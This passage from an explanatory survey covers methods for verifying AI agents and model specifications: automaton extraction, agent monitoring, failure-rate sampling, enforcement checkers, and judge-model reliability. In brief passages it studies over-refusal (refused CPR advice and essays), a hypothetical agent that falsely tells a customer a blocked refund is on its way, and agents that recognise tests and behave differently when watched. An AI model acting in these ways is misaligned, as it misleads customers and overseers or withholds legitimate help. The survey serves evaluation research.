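Another approach is to learn a small model of the network and check the small model instead, as Jeppu and colleagues do for code. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried this in 2018 with recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time and summarise what they have read so far as a list of numbers. They used Angluin's queries, with the network in place of the person. Running the network on a string answers a membership query.

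Equivalence queries were harder to answer, because an automaton couldn't be compared with the network on every string. The extraction method instead divided the possible summaries into a finite number of regions, which gave a second, rougher automaton of the same network. Whenever the two automata disagreed about a string, the method ran the network on it. The result either corrected the first automaton or showed that the regions were too coarse. The search stopped when the two agreed, but both were approximations, so their agreement didn't prove that either matched the network.

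The search was still good at finding mistakes. One network had learned to recognise simplified email addresses and classified every example in its training and test sets correctly. The search quickly found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to treat this way because they don't compress the text into a summary of fixed size. In *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (2024), Adriaensen and Maene nevertheless extracted automata from small transformers they had trained on artificial languages that a finite automaton can describe exactly. Nobody has reason to expect a small automaton to describe a chat model's replies.

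For an agent, a more promising approach is to ignore the wording and record only events, such as "customer verified" and "refund issued". Koohestani (2025) does this in *AgentGuard*, a proposed tool that monitors an agent, estimates the probability of each transition between states, and uses a model checker to calculate the probability of a failure. This gives the developer a readable summary of what the agent has been doing.

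The calculation assumes that the recorded state is enough to predict what happens next, which is the same claim about the system again. Suppose the agent has refused unverified customers 500 times and has never paid one. The learned model would estimate the probability of a refund from that state as about zero, even if the agent would pay any customer who mentioned a lawyer and none of the 500 did. Adding a state for "mentions a lawyer" would fix this gap, but someone would have to know about it first.

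### Specifying and testing a failure rate

If nobody can prove that the agent never breaks the rule, the developer can require that it break the rule only rarely. For example, they might require the probability of a forbidden refund to be at most 1 in 10,000 per conversation. A single bad refund doesn't violate this specification, so the developer can't tell from a yes/no label on one behaviour whether the agent meets it. They have to estimate the probability from many conversations.

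By the sampling bound given earlier, 30,000 random tests without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. If one test fails, they rule out only rates above about 1.6 in 10,000, and the developer would have needed about 47,000 tests with one failure to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000. One successful test rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent at the same confidence level.

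A model can break the refund rule in five of the eight kinds of request, one for each class the developer rejected. By the same calculation, limiting the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 in each of these kinds takes 30,000 tests, or 150,000 in total. To be 95 per cent confident in all five limits at once, the developer would need about 230,000 tests, compared with the 16 labels ConstructFormula needed to find the rule.

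Nobody has to label these tests by hand, because the values of v, s, m and r come from the company's records and the finished formula can judge every conversation automatically. Automatic judging is less straightforward with neural predicates. If a model that looks for misleading refusals wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, 30,000 honest refusals will produce about 300 false alarms for someone to read. Misses are worse, because if the model fails to flag a particular kind of half-truth every time, more tests won't reveal the error.

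Similar methods can provide statistical guarantees for networks that are too large to verify. NNV, one of the tools in the competition, includes a method based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of results to set limits that hold with a stated probability. Ladner and colleagues report that this method scales better to large networks but can't give a proof.

An overall failure rate also conceals how the failures are spread. Consider two agents that each make a forbidden refund in 1 conversation in 10,000:

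- The first fails at random, with the same small probability in every conversation.
- The second fails every time a customer uses a certain phrase, which 1 customer in 10,000 happens to use.

These agents are hard to tell apart with random tests, but they differ in how easily a dishonest customer can exploit them. The customer would need 10,000 attempts at the first agent for a 63 per cent chance of success, but only the phrase for the second. If somebody posts the phrase online, the second agent's failure rate will rise although the agent hasn't changed. A developer can distinguish the two by repeating each failed conversation many times, provided the tests include a failure.

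The limit on the failure rate therefore holds only for conversations drawn the same way as the tests. It doesn't cover customers trying to find a weakness, or a new model the provider installs later. If the agent can recognise tests, the limit doesn't cover ordinary use either. Even a true rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 forbidden refunds in a million conversations.

### Enforcing the rule instead of proving that the agent follows it

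One reply is that the developer doesn't need to know what the agent will do, because a checker such as LeanGuard, described earlier, can block any refund that breaks the rule, however strangely the agent responds to a funeral or a lawyer. The checker is ordinary code, so engineers can prove that it works, and the Anthropic and Signal projects suggest that such proofs will be affordable.

This is a good answer for refunds. The checker removes the need for the claim about the system for this rule, but it makes the claim about the developer more important, because it applies each verdict to a whole class without exception. If the vocabulary lacks a predicate for faulty goods, the checker will wrongly block the same kind of refund every time.

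Enforcement is much weaker when the rule is about what the agent writes. To block misleading refusals, the checker needs a trained model to recognise them, and that model may catch one wording and miss another. The sentence-classifier benchmark paper suggests using small, verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. Such a filter would be reliable for rewordings inside its verified box but uncertain for others.

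Checkers also can't easily enforce a requirement that something happen. A checker can easily block a refund, but if the agent ignores a customer who is owed one, there is no call to block. A separate program could issue the refund when the records show it is due, but the agent would then no longer be making that decision.

Blocking a call can cause a new kind of failure. Suppose the agent tries to refund 400, the checker stops it, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The agent has obeyed r ⇒ v ∧ (s ∨ m), because no refund took place, but it has misled the customer. The developer can find out how often this happens only by testing the agent with the checker switched on.

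## Can a language model replace the solver as the source of test cases?

Companies that build general-purpose models describe in ordinary English how they want the models to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Such a document can forbid condescension by using the word, so the missing vocabulary is no longer an obstacle. But a solver can't search the document for gaps or contradictions, because it contains no formulae.

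Both companies deliberately leave much to interpretation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts following clear rules with exercising good judgement, and keeps firm rules mainly for a few high-stakes matters. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec opens with the company's general goals. These goals matter when the rest of the text is ambiguous, but they aren't instructions to the model.

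A language model can write test cases for a document like this, and a person can still say yes or no to each one.

### The loop without a solver

Roy and Huang's program computes its distinguishing cases from formulas, and so, for the most part, does PICK. With prose, the loop looks like this:

1. A language model writes a request and a reply on which two readings of the text give different verdicts.
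2. A person decides whether the reply is acceptable.
3. The person, or a model, revises the text so that it clearly gives that verdict.
4. Judges, usually language models, apply the new text to this case, to all the earlier ones and to some fresh ones. If they disagree, the loop starts again.

Each step resembles one in the formal method, but without its guarantee:

| With formulas | With prose | What is lost |
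|---|---|---|
| The candidates are all formulas up to a certain size | The candidates are whatever readings the models come up with | A complete list of candidates |
| A solver searches for a distinguishing case | A language model tries to write one | Completeness: a failed search doesn't mean there is no such case |
| "Unsat" proves that two candidates are equivalent | Judges agree on every case they have seen | Proof that two readings agree |
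| The loop ends when no rival is left | The loop ends when disagreement is low or the money runs out | A rule for stopping |

A language model may also write test cases that violate the constraints it was given, while a solver's always satisfy them. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 both succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time, but Opus had trouble writing cases that met the earlier requirements. Newer models probably do better, but someone still has to check their test cases against the constraints.

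The search is easier when part of the specification is formal. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) looks for valid messages that a protocol's prose doesn't specify how to handle. A formal grammar defines which messages are valid. No such grammar exists for what people might say to a chatbot.

### Two rounds on one sentence

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published rules, using prompts written by a language model. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each of 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and language models judged the responses of 16 models. When a company's own model both answered and judged, 82 per cent of responses were judged compliant for Anthropic, 76 per cent for OpenAI and 64 per cent for Google.

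Most models scored badly on a statement that tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to "avoid providing advice that if improper could result in immediate physical harm". The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the statement's wording and the judges' tendency to apply it literally rather than as intended.

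The word "improper" is ambiguous. A strict reading of the sentence forbids any advice that could injure someone if carried out badly, while a looser one forbids only advice that is wrong for the situation. The cases, answers and revisions below are made up for illustration.

In the test case for round one, a user's father has collapsed and isn't breathing, and an ambulance is on its way. The reply explains how to do chest compressions. This is unacceptable under the strict reading, because compressions can break ribs, but acceptable under the looser one. The developer accepts the reply and changes the sentence to "Avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if carried out badly, except standard first aid in an emergency."

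In round two, the language model looks for two readings of "standard first aid". It writes a case in which a hiker's friend is bleeding heavily from the leg, and the reply goes straight to making a tourniquet out of a belt. The reply is acceptable under one reading, because first-aid courses cover tourniquets, but not under the other, because the standard first step is to press hard on the wound. The developer doesn't know which reading is right, asks an emergency doctor, and then rejects the reply. The exception becomes "except first aid that current guidelines recommend for an untrained bystander in that situation."

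The judges then go back to the first case, which still passes. But suppose the next user is a nurse, asking about a technique that the guidelines reserve for trained people. The words "untrained bystander" have created an ambiguity that the original sentence didn't have. Every useful label in Roy and Huang's method shrinks a fixed set of candidates, but each revision here adds words that can themselves be read in several ways, so the loop may never run out of cases.

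### Looking for cases on which models disagree

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest search of this kind in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values, plus versions in which the user leaned towards one of them. In one example, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

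This produced more than 410,000 requests, of which Zhang and colleagues kept about 300,000 that were reasonably distinct. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale for each value, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it), and a model rated every response on these scales. A request's disagreement score is the standard deviation of its twelve ratings, using the value for which that is larger. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

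Models from different companies may disagree because their developers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared five OpenAI models with the Model Spec that OpenAI wrote for them. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and voted on each response. A response failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 requests of each kind:

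| Requests | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Within the OpenAI group, all five failed on 0.7 per cent of requests at the lowest level of disagreement and on 9.7 per cent at the highest.

If five quite different responses all break the rules, there may be no response that satisfies them. Zhang and colleagues found real examples of this. When a user asks for risky information that could have a legitimate research use, answering may break the safety rules, and refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions. A developer who rejected both paying and not paying the same refund would have made the same mistake. But all five models may simply have behaved badly, so somebody has to read the case to find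 out.

Disagreement between models can also point to a missing rule when every response passes. When asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others didn't. The judges passed both kinds of response, although most developers would surely prefer the first.

The method can't find a problem when all the models behave alike. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Only the compliance check revealed this conflict. The models that write the requests also often refused to write about dangerous subjects, so the collection underrepresents serious biological and chemical risks, where a developer would particularly want to find gaps.

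A single model may also overlook an ambiguity, and it is then unlikely to write a test case that separates the possible readings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge who asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can mean changing the look of the land or maintaining its plants, among other things, and an answer that gives only one meaning hides the others.

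### Can the judges be trusted?

Zhang and colleagues' judges often disagreed. Any two of them gave the same verdict between 68 and 77 per cent of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The measured failure rate therefore depends heavily on the voting rule. At the highest level of disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7 per cent of requests by majority vote, but on 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection was enough.

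Some of the split verdicts are useful. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. o3 passed the response because everything in it was true, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed it for leaving out established science. The Model Spec requires factual accuracy but doesn't settle whether a deliberate omission breaks that rule, so this is a good case to put to a person. Newer judges still disagree. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google looked for contradictions in companies' privacy policies, and the kappa for each pair of judges was between 0.42 and 0.59.

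A judge model can also give inconsistent verdicts on the same conversation. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 conversations and a simplified Model Spec with 57 rules. The models judged each conversation once with all the rules and again with one rule at a time. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and said to try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation of the rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but not when given all 57.

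Depending on the model, between 65 and 79 per cent of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and the models were nearly always more lenient when they saw the full set. Zhang and colleagues' judges read the whole Model Spec at once, so they may have missed violations too.

Liao and colleagues also report that a model's overall verdict conflicted with its separate verdicts in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Part of that increase comes from random errors adding up, as they do with neural predicates. If 2 per cent of separate checks gave a false alarm, 57 independent checks would produce at least one in about 68 per cent of conversations. The increase is therefore less informative than the leniency on individual rules, which random errors don't explain.

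Testing a revised sentence on its own is therefore not enough for step 4 of the loop. The sentence may produce the right verdict alone but fail to do so once it is back in the document.

### Revising the text until the judges agree

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) automated the revision step in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They first had five models apply 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

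They then chose five especially ambiguous rules for revision. One model judged each conversation twelve times, each time with a different instruction about how to interpret rules. One instruction was to read them narrowly and another was to read them broadly, as lawyers do with statutes. He and colleagues measured the disagreement by its entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the twelve readings that gave a particular verdict, and the sum covers all the verdicts. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 if all twelve readings agree, 0.41 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly.

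In the simpler of their two methods, a second model proposes ten new wordings per round, and the program keeps the one with the lowest average D. It stops after ten rounds, or sooner if a round improves the average by less than 0.01. Meeting that threshold shows only that the search has stopped making progress on a small set of conversations.

The rewording worked very well by this measure. One rule originally required each response to "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty", and other degrading treatment. The new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. Average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027 on 5,000 new conversations. The original rule left room for argument about almost every ordinary reply, because a reply such as a pasta recipe doesn't discourage torture. The same recipe clearly follows the new version, because it doesn't promote torture.

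But the two rules differ. If a user praises torture and the model politely changes the subject, the response satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. (The paper's discussion swaps the old and new wordings.) Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a case like this one would have made the difference much easier to see. He et al. acknowledge that their method makes verdicts more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they match what the rule's author intended.

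More agreement can even come with more error. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models whether ordinary code could check particular legal requirements. Giving them a detailed procedure with worked examples made them agree more often, but they were right in only 57.7 per cent of the cases where this produced new agreement. Where they had agreed without the extra help, they were right 88.8 per cent of the time. (A language model helped to produce the reference answers, so these figures are approximate.)

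Liao and colleagues built RULEFORGE, a successor to He and colleagues' method. One agent writes conversations on which the current rules are ambiguous, and another revises the rules. In the two best of ten runs, the revisions added explicit priorities and exceptions. They removed the conflict between overall and separate verdicts in 18 and 21 per cent of new conversations, and created a new conflict in 4 per cent. Stating which rule takes priority is a sensible repair, since the judges otherwise have to decide. But the same model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote the conversations, revised the rules and judged the results, so there is the same risk of a shared misreading as in SCOPE. Liao and colleagues advise people to check every revision.

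None of these experiments includes step 2 of the loop, in which a person with authority over the document decides the case. They show that language models can find ambiguous passages and make one another agree about them. Whether the revised text is closer to what the developer wants is still untested. OpenAI comes closer to the full loop. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company keeps a set of challenging prompts and plans to add cases, especially from real use, that the Model Spec doesn't yet fully address.

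### Asking people: open questions or yes/no labels?

A language model can also ask the developer open questions, such as "What should happen if the customer is in a hurry?", which a solver can't do. In an early experiment with 388 people, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared open questions, general yes/no questions ("Do you enjoy reading articles about health?") and questions about specific cases that GPT-4 had made up. GPT-4 questioned each person for up to five minutes about which articles they liked, when it is acceptable to steal bread, or which email addresses a website should accept, then predicted their answers to new cases.

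In every setting, general yes/no questions led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the participant, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Open questions did particularly well for articles. The email address setting is the most like a formal specification, and there only labelling specific cases led to significantly better predictions than knowing nothing about the person. Written paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. Participants also tended to find labelling cases and answering yes/no questions less demanding than writing.

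Later evidence also favours short questions. *ProCompNav* (2026) studies a robot that asks questions to find out which object a user means. All 20 people in one of its studies preferred yes/no questions, which took them a median of 2.69 seconds to answer, compared with 9.25 seconds for open ones. Of the open answers in Korean, 89 per cent had three words or fewer, while language models playing the user gave much longer answers. Experiments with simulated users, such as the one by Allaham and colleagues described earlier, may therefore overestimate how much a developer would say in answer to an open question.

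But finding an object takes less explanation than writing a policy. Like a thumbs down in AWS's service, a "no" to the tourniquet reply doesn't show what to change. It seems best to ask for a label first, and for a reason only when the text needs changing. *DoubleAgents* (2025) does roughly this in a tool that helps people organise seminars. When a speaker asks to present by video and no policy covers it, the tool describes the request, asks the organiser what to do, and uses the answer to refine its written policies. The case is real, so nobody has to wonder whether it could happen.

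Like EvalGen's users, participants in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) refined their standards while judging cases, and credited the varied borderline examples for this. They also liked having a language model suggest why they might have rejected something. These suggestions save effort, but they can be wrong, and a person who accepts a wrong one too quickly puts the error into the text, much as a careless hint does in Roy and Huang's program.

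Some cases need an expert. *PolicyPad* (2025) studied nine mental health experts as they drafted policies for language models over 15 weeks, and found that the experts wanted to try out their ideas quickly on realistic conversations. Without an expert's help, a developer would be guessing about many of the cases, as with the tourniquet.

### What belongs in prose and what belongs in a formula?

The strongest argument for prose is that it can cover things nobody has managed to define, such as condescension. It can also give reasons, and these affect what a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. Prose can explain why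 a response was right, which examples alone leave open.

A formula is better when a machine has to apply it. A solver can prove that two formal rules never conflict, but a contradiction in the Model Spec is found only if somebody happens to write a case that exposes it. Formal rules also make it easier to correct one part without affecting the rest. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing contracts, uses a language model to answer questions about a contract and formal rules to combine the answers. One question asked whether information had to be marked confidential "at the time of disclosure", which added a time limit that the lawyers didn't intend. They reworded that question and left the formula and all the other questions unchanged. Liao and colleagues found that in a purely prose document, the surrounding text can change how a model applies a rule.

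For the refund agent, the developer can keep the rule r ⇒ v ∧ (s ∨ m) as a formula that a checker enforces, and write the requirements not to mislead customers or talk down to them in prose, with the labelled cases as examples.

A developer should decide themselves which requirements code can check and which need judgement. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. The four models disagreed about many such requirements in legal texts. They all tended to classify the rules for a deployed agent as checkable by code alone, and a developer who relied on those classifications would have a checker that approved cases nobody had assessed.
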